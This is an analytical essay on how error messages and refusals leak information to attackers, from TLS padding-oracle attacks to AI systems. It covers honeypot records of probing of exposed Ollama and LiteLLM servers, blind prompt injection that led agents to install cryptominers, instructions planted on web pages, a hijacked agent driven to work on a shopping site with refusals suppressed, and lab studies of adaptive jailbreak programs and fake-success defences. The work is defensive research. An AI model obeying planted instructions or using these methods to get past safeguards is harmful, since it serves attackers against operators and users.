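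Serge Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed a similar problem in a different kind of encryption, which handles data in blocks and fills up the last block with padding. If a server reveals whether the padding is correct, an attacker can decrypt an eight-byte block in about 1,024 queries on average. The attacker can work on one byte at a time, and each byte has 256 possible values, so finding one takes about 128 tries. Guessing all eight at once would involve 256⁸ possibilities, or about 18 quintillion. The attack is feasible because the server's replies reveal partial success, and refusals from AI models may sometimes do so too.

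TLS had some protection because it ended the connection and discarded the keys after an error. A wrong guess therefore ended the attack on that connection, and an attacker had only a 1 in 256 chance of guessing a byte correctly on the first try. But some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password again. Canvel and colleagues used this to spread the attack over many connections.

Sending no error message didn't solve the problem either. Under IPsec, another security protocol, a receiver discards a malformed message and records it in a log. Vaudenay suspected that an attacker could still learn something from the receiver's inactivity. Later, in *Plaintext-Recovery Attacks Against Datagram TLS*, AlFardan and Paterson measured small differences in how long the computer took to process each packet, and used them to decrypt traffic in a version of TLS that sends no error messages.

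### A leak that seemed too small to matter

By 2013, the TLS standard required servers to return the same error for bad padding as for a failed integrity check, and to take essentially the same time over both. But a server can't tell where a message with bad padding ends, so it has to guess how much data to check. According to the standard, its solution left "a small timing channel" that was not believed to be exploitable.

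They were wrong, as AlFardan and Paterson showed that year in *Lucky Thirteen*. The timing difference was a few hundred clock cycles, far less than a millionth of a second. In its simplest form, the attack needed about 8.4 million connections to recover one block of data, and the attacker had to be on the same local network. With malicious code running in the victim's browser, the attacker could recover a login cookie using about 8,200 connections per byte. AlFardan and Paterson didn't think the attack was a significant danger to ordinary users at the time, but they noted that attacks only get better.

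Adding a random delay to each reply slows a timing attack but doesn't stop it, because the attacker can average many measurements. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so if random delays double the noise, the attacker needs four times as many measurements for the same accuracy.

Two years earlier, Paterson and others had proved that this part of TLS was secure, assuming that an attacker couldn't tell why a message had failed. The proof was correct, but real implementations didn't satisfy the assumption.

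### The 1998 attack, nineteen years later

Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, report that a November 2017 scan found Bleichenbacher's original weakness in 2.8 percent of the million most popular websites. When they included the results of earlier scans, 27 percent of the top 100 sites were vulnerable. They call these figures rough estimates, but they also used the flaw to sign a message with Facebook's private key.

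Most of these servers no longer returned an obviously different error. They gave the answer away in other ways, some of which appear below.

| System | Reply to a well-formed message | Reply to a malformed message |
|---|---|---|
| Some F5 products | One error | The same error twice |
| Citrix NetScaler, with one type of encryption | Connection reset | No reply until the connection timed out |
| Cisco ASA | No reply until the connection timed out | Connection reset |
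| Facebook, after its first fix | Server waits for the next message | Server closes the connection |

Facebook's experience shows how easily a fix can miss something. The original bug came from the company's own modifications to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Facebook fixed it within a week, but Böck and colleagues found they could still tell the two cases apart if they left out the last part of the exchange. Facebook fixed that within a week too.

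OpenSSL handled these errors correctly, which is probably why most websites were safe. The rate of vulnerability was much higher among the top 100 sites because many large sites used equipment from F5. A few suppliers' decisions about error handling therefore determined whether thousands of sites were vulnerable.

An attack also needs more queries when the oracle reveals less. An improved version of Bleichenbacher's method needs about 10,000 queries on average with the most informative kind of server and about 18 million with the least informative. Making error messages only partly uniform can therefore increase the number of queries by a factor of up to 1,800. That may deter an attacker, especially if the operator notices millions of failed connections.

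The survey looked only for differences that didn't require precise timing, so some of the sites that passed may still have been vulnerable. In 2023, Hubert Kario of the software company Red Hat published the Marvin attack, which used response times to make Bleichenbacher's 25-year-old method work again against several cryptographic libraries.

### Hiding a weakness or removing it

These failures suggest that uniform replies protect a secret only if everything an attacker can observe is the same, including the number of messages, the state of the connection and the time taken. Every implementation and every later update has to meet this condition, because an attacker only has to find one exception.

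The vulnerable server doesn't have to be the one the attacker is targeting. WhatsApp's main website was safe in the ROBOT survey, but several of its other servers were not, and they held a certificate that was also valid for the main site. Böck and colleagues think a fast enough attack on those servers would have let someone impersonate the main site.

The alternative is to change the system so that its answer is no longer useful to an attacker. For block encryption, this means authenticated encryption, which *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) advocated soon after Vaudenay's discovery. In one common design, the sender encrypts the message and then adds a code that only someone with the right key can produce. The receiver checks the code before doing anything else. An altered message fails this check whatever its padding looks like, so the error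 reveals nothing about the contents. TLS originally encrypted the message and added the code in the wrong order, as Adam Langley points out in *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), a post on his blog ImperialViolet.

TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked and the type of block encryption that Vaudenay attacked. Böck and colleagues thought this should have happened much sooner. The instructions for hiding the 1998 flaw had become longer and more complicated with each version of TLS, and many companies still got them wrong.

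But a new protocol helps only if people stop using the old one. In January 2013, only 11.4 percent of 200,000 websites in one survey supported TLS 1.2, the first version to offer authenticated encryption. The following year, researchers at Google announced POODLE, an attack that exploited the way browsers fell back to SSL 3.0 when a newer version failed. It needed an average of only 256 requests to recover each byte.

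Dropping old methods also inconveniences some users, though perhaps not many. The internet company Cloudflare told Böck and colleagues that about 1 percent of connections to its servers still used RSA key exchange. On one author's mail server, the only people who depended on it had old Android phones. Owners of Cisco's ACE devices couldn't disable RSA key exchange, because every encryption option on the devices used it. Cisco had stopped supporting the devices and wouldn't issue a fix.

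### Does secrecy buy time?

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Security engineers often cite it against defences that depend on attackers not knowing how a system works, because a design is much harder to keep secret or replace than a key.

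A uniform error message doesn't necessarily violate this principle. Bleichenbacher's attacker knows exactly how the server works, and the message is meant to protect the contents of somebody's communication, which are a legitimate secret. A spam filter or cheat detector is different because it may stop working once attackers know its rules. Its operator can't rely on keeping them secret forever, but may still benefit from keeping them secret for a few weeks.

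This is why some online games delay their bans. If a game bans cheaters as soon as it detects them, the people who sell cheating software can change one feature at a time and see which version survives. If it bans the cheaters together weeks later, the sellers find it harder to tell what the game detected.

Gabe Newell, the head of the game company Valve, gave a rare example in a 2014 Reddit post. Some cheat sellers had their software contact a server to confirm that the customer had paid. Valve's detection software looked for traces of those contacts and marked the players for a future ban. This check caught 570 cheaters and worked for 13 days, which Newell described as fairly typical, before the sellers found a way around it.

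A secret rule can be useful for a while, as it was for those 13 days, but it is unclear how much of that time was due to delaying the bans. Cheat sellers can examine Valve's software because it runs on players' own computers, so they may have discovered the check without waiting for any bans. A game company could measure the effect of delay by banning a random half of detected cheaters immediately and the rest later, using different detection rules for different cheats, and comparing how long each rule lasted.

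Social networks have a similar reason to hide their responses to spammers. *Facebook Immune System* (2011), by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a cycle in which spammers attack, Facebook detects and blocks them, and the spammers eventually notice and change their methods. The paper suggests obscuring Facebook's responses so that spammers take as long as possible to notice.

However, delaying bans exposes other players to cheaters for longer. Suppose a detector finds 50 cheaters a day, and cheat sellers can get around it two days after the first ban. Immediate bans would catch about 100 people. Waiting 30 days and then banning everyone at once would catch about 1,500, but each would keep playing for an extra 15 days on average. That may be worthwhile for a game, but it would be much less so if each extra day let an attacker steal more money.

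Batching also gives less protection against attackers with many accounts. Someone testing 100 variations with a single account would need 100 rounds of bans, or more than eight years of monthly rounds. Someone with 100 accounts could test one variation on each and learn the results from a single round. They still couldn't use each answer to choose the next question, as Bleichenbacher's attack requires, so batching is most useful against attacks that depend on a long series of replies.

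## What attackers have been seen doing to deployed AI systems

Most public evidence about attacks on deployed AI comes from honeypots. GreyNoise ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, and recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of those sessions over eleven days, and their queries included a question about the number of US states.

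### What harmless questions reveal

The senders ran roughly 1,100 sessions for each model endpoint they tried. They used both OpenAI's and Google's request formats, and asked for models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

The attackers' questions suit someone choosing targets. Every server gets the same ones, so a program can compare the answers. A greeting shows whether the server replies at all. The question of how many US states there are has one right answer, so a program can check the reply. Some messages also asked for the date and the name of the model, and about 2,000 asked how many times a letter appears in a word, which weaker models have often got wrong. These questions would be much less useful for refining an attack, since they don't test any defences.

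GreyNoise's counts for the five messages the senders used add up to 88,570, which is 8,101 more than the number of sessions. GreyNoise doesn't explain the difference, but some sessions may have contained more than one message. The senders left 8,073 messages empty, just 28 fewer than the difference, so perhaps their software often sent an empty message alongside a real question.

GreyNoise based its inference that the senders were building target lists partly on earlier attempts from both addresses to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities in other software. These attempts make criminal intent more likely, but a honeypot records only what visitors send, so its records can't confirm their intent.

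Other defenders noticed similar probes. According to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reported harmless questions from people looking for models that didn't require a password. The newsletter post *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* notes that, a day before GreyNoise published, another group, Defused, had described someone querying several kinds of decoy for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude models.

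In a second campaign, which worried GreyNoise less, the senders tried to make the decoy contact a web address they controlled. If the contact (a "callback") arrived, they knew the server would fetch whatever an outsider told it to. The attempts came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99 percent had the same technical signature, so the senders probably shared a tool. GreyNoise thinks they were mostly security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws, but suspects some were going too far, given the scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions over Christmas.

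Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* presents the same technique as more suspicious. Zenity's decoys received a few dozen such requests from three addresses in March and April 2026. Security services had already flagged some of the addresses as malicious, and one was an exit point of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But many people share a Tor exit, so its bad reputation is only weak evidence that this particular visitor was malicious.

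### Researchers and criminals send the same probes

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, ran several kinds of decoy from 22 February to 3 June 2026. About 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, only checked whether a model was running or which version of the software it used. About 31,000 more read the list of available models. Just 446 asked the model to identify itself.

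The last number is probably low because attackers seldom need to ask. Software like Ollama lists its models for anyone who requests them, unless the operator requires a password. Fingerprinting a model from its answers is more useful when the list is hidden or might be false. Zenity Labs thinks a model's identity can be the most useful fact in choosing a target, since a large or uncensored model is valuable in itself.

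Several services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses in this study as suspicious or malicious. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports less alarming results from a decoy that ran for 72 hours in May 2026. One operator, which looked like a commercial or research scanner, sent 75.7 percent of the traffic from seven addresses. Only one of the five kinds of visitor that CyberDesserts distinguished was clearly malicious, and those visitors wanted passwords and cloud credentials rather than the AI.

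Honest researchers also send test prompts. For *Ollama Drama*, Censys, which runs a search engine for internet-connected machines, sent one test prompt to each of about 10,600 exposed Ollama servers, and around 1,500 answered. An operator who saw only that prompt couldn't have known whether it came from a researcher or an attacker.

Censys also found that over half of the hosts with an open Ollama server were on one of Amazon's networks, and suspected that some of these were honeypots. If so, attackers already face a fair number of decoys, which gives them more reason to check each target.

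### From an answer to a sale

Attackers can look up these servers on search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which continually scan the internet. On 11 May 2026 they listed roughly 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama servers, according to CyberDesserts. A public index therefore partly serves as a sucker list, but it doesn't necessarily show which servers will process a stranger's requests for free.

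In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe a group that seems to collect this missing information in order to sell it. The company's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel describe three steps in the operation.

1. Someone finds exposed AI servers, through the public search engines or by scanning for them.
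2. A tester tries common placeholder passwords, lists the models and judges the quality of the answers. This happened two to eight hours after a public scan, on average.
3. A marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers, without the providers' permission.

The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram, and its prices were 40 to 60 percent below the normal ones, according to Cohen and Fogel.

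GreyNoise and Pillar seem to have observed the same tester. The internet address that Cohen and Fogel connect to the marketplace is one of the two GreyNoise reported, and it produced 30,514 of the 80,469 sessions. This makes GreyNoise's inference about target lists considerably more convincing, because at least one of the senders may have been supplying the marketplace.

The evidence is weakest on the step from testing to selling. Cohen and Fogel place the tester and the marketplace in the same block of 256 addresses, at a host with thousands of abuse complaints, but such a host may have many bad customers, so the two could be unrelated. They don't show that the marketplace sold access to any server the tester had checked. The marketplace could have got its access elsewhere, for example from stolen passwords. Investigators could test the link by giving each decoy a harmless quirk, such as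 an odd spelling in its answers, and then buying access from the marketplace to see whether the quirk appeared.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. These companies have little reason to invent data, but they choose which findings to publish, and they have less reason to publish when they see few attacks. Their counts are also hard to compare, since one company may count sessions and another requests, so the counts are not good evidence of a trend.

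### Do attackers come back?

The best evidence of repeated use comes from Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*. One group that had used up its paid credits was running a team of five AI agents through other people's exposed servers. Error logs showed that it had set up one of Zenity's decoys as an automatic backup for when its usual supply failed. The group had evidently recorded that the server answered and was relying on it for later work.

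Stealing access to a model is unusually easy to repeat against the same victim, because a server that responds today can usually respond again tomorrow. A fraudster who empties a bank account has to wait until the victim has more money. Someone stealing model access also has a practical reason to prefer a server they have already tested.

Some attackers used the stolen access to attack other targets. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who did this through Zenity's decoys between March and May 2026. Two of them ran automated hacking tools, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. In one case, the attacker told an agent to work on a French shopping site for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The logs contained repeated commands to retry, so a person was probably steering the agent.

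Other visitors returned repeatedly without using the model for anything. One address sent the same greeting to all eight models on Zenity Labs' Ollama decoys, 2,619 times each. If the greetings were evenly spaced over the study, each model received one about every 55 minutes. Someone who depends on stolen access might do this to see what still works, and so might a researcher measuring how long servers stay exposed.

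A visitor to the CyberDesserts decoy had a similar routine, and its behaviour comes closest to testing whether the content of replies matters. It asked for a one-word answer, but the decoy always returned a generic placeholder. The visitor still came back about every 45 minutes, sending 30 such requests over at least 21 hours. CyberDesserts concludes that it was checking only whether the server accepted requests and returned something in the right format.

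This suggests that a wrong answer isn't enough to deter this kind of visitor. But the decoy always replied, so nobody knows whether silence would have worked better. CyberDesserts thinks the visitor was more likely to be a researcher or a young company than a criminal.

The busiest visitor to the same decoy, by contrast, came in two waves over 31 hours and then stayed away for the remaining 41, even though it had found many services that answered. Perhaps it had finished its list, or passed the list to someone who came after the study ended. CyberDesserts saw no attack aimed at the AI itself, but 72 hours may be too short to catch attackers who wait before returning.

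Averages over longer periods don't show whether attackers return. *OllamaDrama* (2026) covers four decoys that received 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, an average of about 104 per address. An attacker could easily make 104 requests in one visit, or return from a different address and look like somebody new.

No published study seems to compare decoys that answer with otherwise identical decoys that don't. One difficulty is that a machine that is silent from the start may never appear in the public search engines, so fewer attackers will find it, which would look like attackers losing interest. A better design would let every decoy answer at first and then silence a random half. Visitors who kept returning to the silent half after the search engines had dropped it would probably be working from their own lists.

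The evidence so far shows that some attackers reuse AI servers that have answered them. It doesn't show how common this is, or how many attackers would have returned regardless of the reply. Many of these servers have no password, which would attract attackers anyway. Checking a server again also takes so little effort that an attacker may not bother to keep track of which servers answered last time.

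### Attacks that don't need a written reply

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that ran software for building agents. It includes the clearest published case of a system's reaction leading to a further attack, though the case involved no written answer.

The attackers sent each agent an instruction to look up an internet address that they controlled. An agent would do so if it obeyed and had a tool for running commands. Each address contained a code for that target, so the attackers could tell from a lookup which machine had obeyed. They then had that machine fetch a second set of commands. In the successful cases, they installed a cryptominer, a program that used the machine to earn cryptocurrency.

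Wiz calls this blind prompt injection because the attacker never needs to see what the agent writes. A uniform reply would have made no difference, but blocking the machine's outgoing connections might have, since the lookup identified it as a viable target. Wiz didn't capture the wording of the prompts and inferred what had happened from the programs that ran on the decoys, so some of these attacks may have used an ordinary software flaw instead.

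Wiz also saw attackers ask a model to name itself before deciding what to do with a server. The servers were decoys imitating LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several AI companies and stores the customer's passwords for all of them. Wiz says the attacker could steal the password, use up the customer's allowance or move on to another target, depending on which company's model was behind the gateway. This is close to the choice in Herley's model, with the AI model's name as an easily obtained clue to what the target is worth.

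Error messages can also help attackers. When someone tells an Ollama server to fetch a file from another machine, the error it returns depends on whether that machine refuses the connection, doesn't respond or sends back something unexpected. Zenity Labs points out that an outsider could use these differences to map a company's private network, but doesn't report that anyone did.

There are also signs that attackers refined an attack on LiteLLM. The first attempts to exploit a serious flaw reached Zenity's decoys within five days of the flaw's publication in April 2026. Over the next six weeks, eight addresses sent nearly 600 requests, which progressed from simple tests to attempts to run commands on the machine. The attackers may have been learning from the replies or working through a script written in advance. Comparing how the same attack proceeds against decoys that return different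 errors would show which.

A decoy holds nothing of value, so it can't show how much real victims lose. Microsoft (2026) found attackers targeting real systems: a LiteLLM gateway, a system for searching documents and a system for automating work. Once attackers get far enough into a machine, they no longer need the AI system's replies. In an attack Akamai analysed on one of its AI decoys, the intruder installed a backdoor and could then run commands without going through the model again.

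### Instructions planted on web pages

All of these attackers contacted the target directly. An attacker can also put an instruction on a web page and wait for an AI system to read it. Researchers can look for such pages without running a decoy.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They then reviewed the matches to exclude the many pages that only discussed prompt injection. Including some results from Shodan and Censys, they found 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages. About one in 124,000 pages in the crawl contained one.

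| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

(The rows add up to more than the total because some instructions had several purposes.)

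Very few of the instructions look like attempts at theft. The websites' own operators wrote about 80 percent of them, and most of the rest were in material posted by other organisations, such as job advertisements. Many of the people who wrote them seem to want to keep AI companies from copying their pages, or at least to annoy those companies. The most common instruction was to produce random numbers.

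Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of the instances. Five of the ten most common appeared on only one or two hosts each, so their high counts came from repetition within a few websites. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of all those affected, and almost always once on each, which looks like the work of a single operator or a single piece of software. These patterns could explain the concentration even if people are not sharing wordings that work.

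Most people who put these instructions on pages also seem to leave them there without refining them. Khodayari and colleagues describe most of the instructions as fixed text that doesn't adapt to the visitor. Of the pages they could find in an archive, 66 percent already contained some injection a year earlier.

### What an obedient agent gives away

The 3,096 instructions for identifying AI bots are the closest to a probe. Khodayari and colleagues found them in places such as application forms, forums, support chats and account sign-up pages. Most were requests for any AI reading them to include specific content in its response. About 598 others were requests for it to contact an outside address or do something else that would reveal it as an AI.

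An employer might hide a line in an application form that asks AI systems to mention a certain flower. If a cover letter mentions the flower, an AI probably wrote it, and that AI reads and obeys text people can't see. The employer may only want to know whether an AI wrote the letter, but a criminal with the same form would care much more that the AI obeys hidden text, because a system that mentions a flower on request might also forward a document.

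A system's reaction also gives some clues about how it works. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages with planted instructions, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models that received the page as plain text.

Small models accounted for 50 of the 81 successes, although they were used in less than a quarter of the trials. More than 60 percent of the successes involved plain text, which lacks the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden. Someone who sees an agent obey a hidden instruction can therefore guess that it probably uses a small model and strips pages to plain text before reading them. This guess is rough because real agents don't use the models and formats in the same proportions as the experiment.

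If an agent doesn't react to an instruction, whoever wrote it learns very little. In nearly all the trials the agent didn't react, so an employer who relied on the flower would miss most AI applicants.

An agent can reveal that it is an AI even when it doesn't follow a planted instruction. The models pointed out the instruction in 838 trials, about ten times as often as they followed it. In the experiment, this warning went to the researchers who had asked for the summary. In a support chat or an application form, it might go to the person who planted the instruction, who would then know that an AI was reading and could spot this kind of text. It would be safer for the agent to warn its own user without telling the website.

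The low success rate needs careful interpretation. Long pages overwhelmed some models, which failed to give a usable answer in about a quarter of the trials with the rawest format and so couldn't follow the attacker's instructions in those trials. Summarizing is also a narrow task, and Khodayari and colleagues note that rates could be higher or lower for other tasks. Even a 1 percent success rate could be plenty for an attacker, because once the text is on a page, each additional agent that reads it costs the attacker almost nothing.

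### Is malicious use growing?

Google searched several versions of the same public crawl and found that the malicious category of injections grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It used Gemini to sort the matches and people to check the results.

Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise is hard to interpret. A 32 percent increase could mean going from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The crawl also covers a somewhat different set of pages each time. Most of the examples were crude and seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work. The security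 company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

A crawl can find instructions planted on web pages, but only a page's owner, or the operator of an agent that visited it, could say how often agents obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues also regard their count as a minimum, since they searched for known phrases and could have missed instructions that were disguised or in other languages.

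Both searches also leave out private email and documents, and they reach little of what is behind a login. A serious attacker would probably rather put an instruction in these places, because that is where an agent is most likely to have access to something worth stealing. The attackers in Wiz's study sent their instructions straight to the agent instead of using a web page. The crude pranks on public websites are therefore weak evidence about what more capable attackers are doing.

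## Laboratory experiments on model replies and defences

Decoy logs seldom show whether a reply changed what an attacker did next. In a laboratory, researchers can choose what a system reveals, run the same attack against each version and count the queries the attack needs to succeed. Most of these experiments test how attackers refine a message and provide little evidence about how they choose targets. Many concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

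### How much one reply can teach

Information theory measures the information in a reply in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A system that shows only whether it blocked a message therefore reveals at most one bit per message.

It usually gives away less, because the attacker can often guess the answer. The average information in an accurate answer is

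H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a "yes". H is called entropy. It equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. If an attacker's messages have a 1 percent chance of getting through, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Bleichenbacher's attack on encryption started slowly for this reason, since almost every early answer was "no".

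An operator could reduce the information further by making some answers wrong. An answer that is wrong at random a fraction e of the time carries at most 1 − H(e) bits. The last column of this table is the inverse of the middle one, and is a rough estimate of how many times as many queries the attacker needs.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Most information per answer | Queries needed, relative to accurate answers |
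|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 34 |

Deliberate errors would do serious harm to honest users. If a wrong answer means that the system does the opposite of what it should, a 10 percent error rate blocks one honest request in ten. It also lets through one in ten of the attacks that the filter caught. The benefit is that the attacker has to send about twice as many messages. At a 40 percent error rate, hardly anyone would use the service. The operator could limit the errors to blocking messages that should be allowed, but then the attacker would know that any message that got through was a real success.

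Attackers can also remove some of the noise by sending the same message several times. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of a wrong answer, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. The operator can stop this by always giving the same answer to the same message, but the attacker can then make small changes to the wording. Random errors therefore look like a poor defence, unless they change only what the attacker sees and not what the system does.

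### Richer replies make attacks faster

Most systems reveal much more than whether they blocked a message. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked seven models to see how much the extra information helps an attacker. Depending on the test, they tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden instructions or recover text that researchers had made it forget.

Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw logits, the scores the model uses to choose each word, needed about a hundred. When the model showed its reasoning, a few dozen were enough.

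The number of queries attackers needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated number of bits leaked per query, so doubling the leak roughly halved the number needed. Exact inverse proportionality would give a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the measured slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03. This was true only of attackers who adapted to the replies. Those who worked through paraphrases without using the replies needed far more queries, and extra information made much less difference to them.

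Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failure needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the number of bits each reply leaks. This can't be a strict minimum. If a reply always revealed a yes-or-no fact correctly, it would leak 1 bit and one query would be enough, but the formula requires nearly seven for a 1 percent chance of failure. The measured relationship is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this formula, although it relies on a neural network's estimates of how much each reply leaked.

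Hiding scores and reasoning may therefore multiply an attacker's work by ten or more. This is worthwhile, but a program can still send a thousand queries cheaply if nobody stops it.

How much an attacker learns depends on the number of replies as well as their content. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, propose that operators limit how much an attacker can learn over a whole interaction. They imagine an attacker who starts uncertain about the system's weaknesses and updates their beliefs after each reply. The operator chooses the design that minimizes a weighted sum of the chance of harm, the information the attacker gains and the cost of the defence, while keeping the system useful enough for honest users.

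Dutta and colleagues suggest drawing the wording of refusals from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses, so that the wording reveals only that the system refused. The refusal itself still carries up to one bit of information, and the reply's length and delay can reveal more, as they did in older encrypted systems. The researchers therefore also suggest controlling both and capping the length of the interaction, which limits the total leak even if each reply reveals a little.

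The researchers didn't test a defence based on this framework, and they acknowledge that the quantities in it are hard to estimate in real systems. A limit on each session also does little against an attacker who can start another session.

### Do refusals help attackers?

In Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, the authors argue that ordinary refusals help attackers improve. They protected a model with a filter and attacked it with PAIR, a program that revises its prompt after each reply. The filter rejected 88 percent of the malicious queries at the first step, but the attacks soon got past it. (The last column is calculated from the middle one.)

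| Step | Attacks that had succeeded so far | Success rate among the remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The figures cover only attacks that eventually succeeded and leave out any that the filter stopped for good, so the 100 percent doesn't mean that the filter always fails.

Still, the attacks do seem to have improved over successive steps. Of those that succeeded within five steps, 12 percent did so at the first step and 44 percent at the fourth. If every attempt had the same chance of working, the first step would have produced at least a fifth of these successes, and no later step would have produced more than the first.

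It is less clear that the refusals improved them, because the program may write more elaborate prompts as it goes along, whatever replies it gets. Researchers could test this by giving some attackers the real refusals and others refusals copied from unrelated conversations.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 jailbreak methods. One method, which uses the target's replies to choose its strategy, succeeded on about 90 percent of requests to two Llama models but only 38.5 and 16 percent of requests to two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. He, Wen and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' highly uniform refusals may have given this method little information to use.

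The gpt-oss models may also be harder to attack. A method that tries random variations without learning from replies did worse on them too, though its success rates fell less, from 96 and 93 percent to 92 and 71 percent. We would expect this pattern if uniform refusals handicap attackers who rely on replies, but the models differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

### Replies that pretend to be a success

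Zhao and colleagues' own defence, called ProAct, gives attackers misleading replies instead of refusals. It works in three steps.

1. A language model checks whether the protected model has refused a request.
2. If so, another model writes a reply that looks harmful but isn't. It might claim, for example, that a meaningless string of emoji contains the instructions in code. This model sees only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to write something that really is harmful.
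3. An evaluator judges whether the reply is convincing and sends it back for improvement if not, up to a fixed number of times.

The attacking program counts the attempt as a success and stops. Zhao and colleagues tested this on six models with four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. The table shows averages from their 96 pairs of results.

| Attack program | Success rate without ProAct | Success rate with ProAct |
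|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

ProAct was least effective against X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over a conversation. When the researchers combined ProAct with a filter on the outputs of GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming's success rate fell to between 0 and 2 percent. DAGR still succeeded 30 to 41 percent of the time against the same combination, although the paper's abstract emphasizes the 0 percent results.

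A misleading reply has an advantage over a conventional filter, which has to catch every attempt. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of attempts. An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. If 91 percent of the blocked attempts instead receive a fake that ends the attack, that chance falls to about 11 percent. (91 percent is how often ProAct's fakes convinced an evaluator in one of the tests, while the other numbers are made up.)

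The tests probably overstate how well ProAct works, because the attacker's judge and ProAct's own evaluator both ran on GPT-4.1-mini. ProAct could in effect test its fakes on a copy of the judge they had to fool. In a separate test, GPT-5 gave 100 of the fakes an average of 4.5 out of 5 for complying with the harmful request, compared with 4.8 from GPT-4.1-mini, so the deception worked on more than one judge. An attacker using one of the much stronger models now available might examine the replies more carefully.

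ProAct had no measurable effect on scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model scored exactly the same with and without it. This is unsurprising because ProAct acts only after a refusal, and models rarely refuse instructions about things like word counts and formatting.

Misleading replies put users at risk when the model mistakes their legitimate questions for malicious ones, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test what happens to these users. For example, a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose of a drug would look for another source after a refusal, but might not after a convincing fake answer. An operator who uses misleading replies therefore needs the model to make this mistake much less often than an operator whose model simply refuses.

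### Attackers who expect deception

Zhao and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know that a success may be fake. Such an attacker wouldn't stop at the first reply that looked right.

Suppose 5 percent of attempts succeed and 91 percent of the failed attempts get a convincing fake success in reply. Only about 5.5 percent of the replies that look successful are real, so the attacker learns almost nothing from an apparent success. On average, the attacker has to check about 18 of these replies to find a real one.

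The value of the deception therefore depends on how much time and money it takes to check a reply. An attacker who wants working code can run it in seconds, and one who wants an agent to send a payment can see whether the money arrives. A fake reply delays these attackers only a little longer than a refusal would. Checking instructions for making a chemical could take days and expensive equipment, so a fake could waste much more of the attacker's time. Honest users would also find it hard to spot a fake in such cases.

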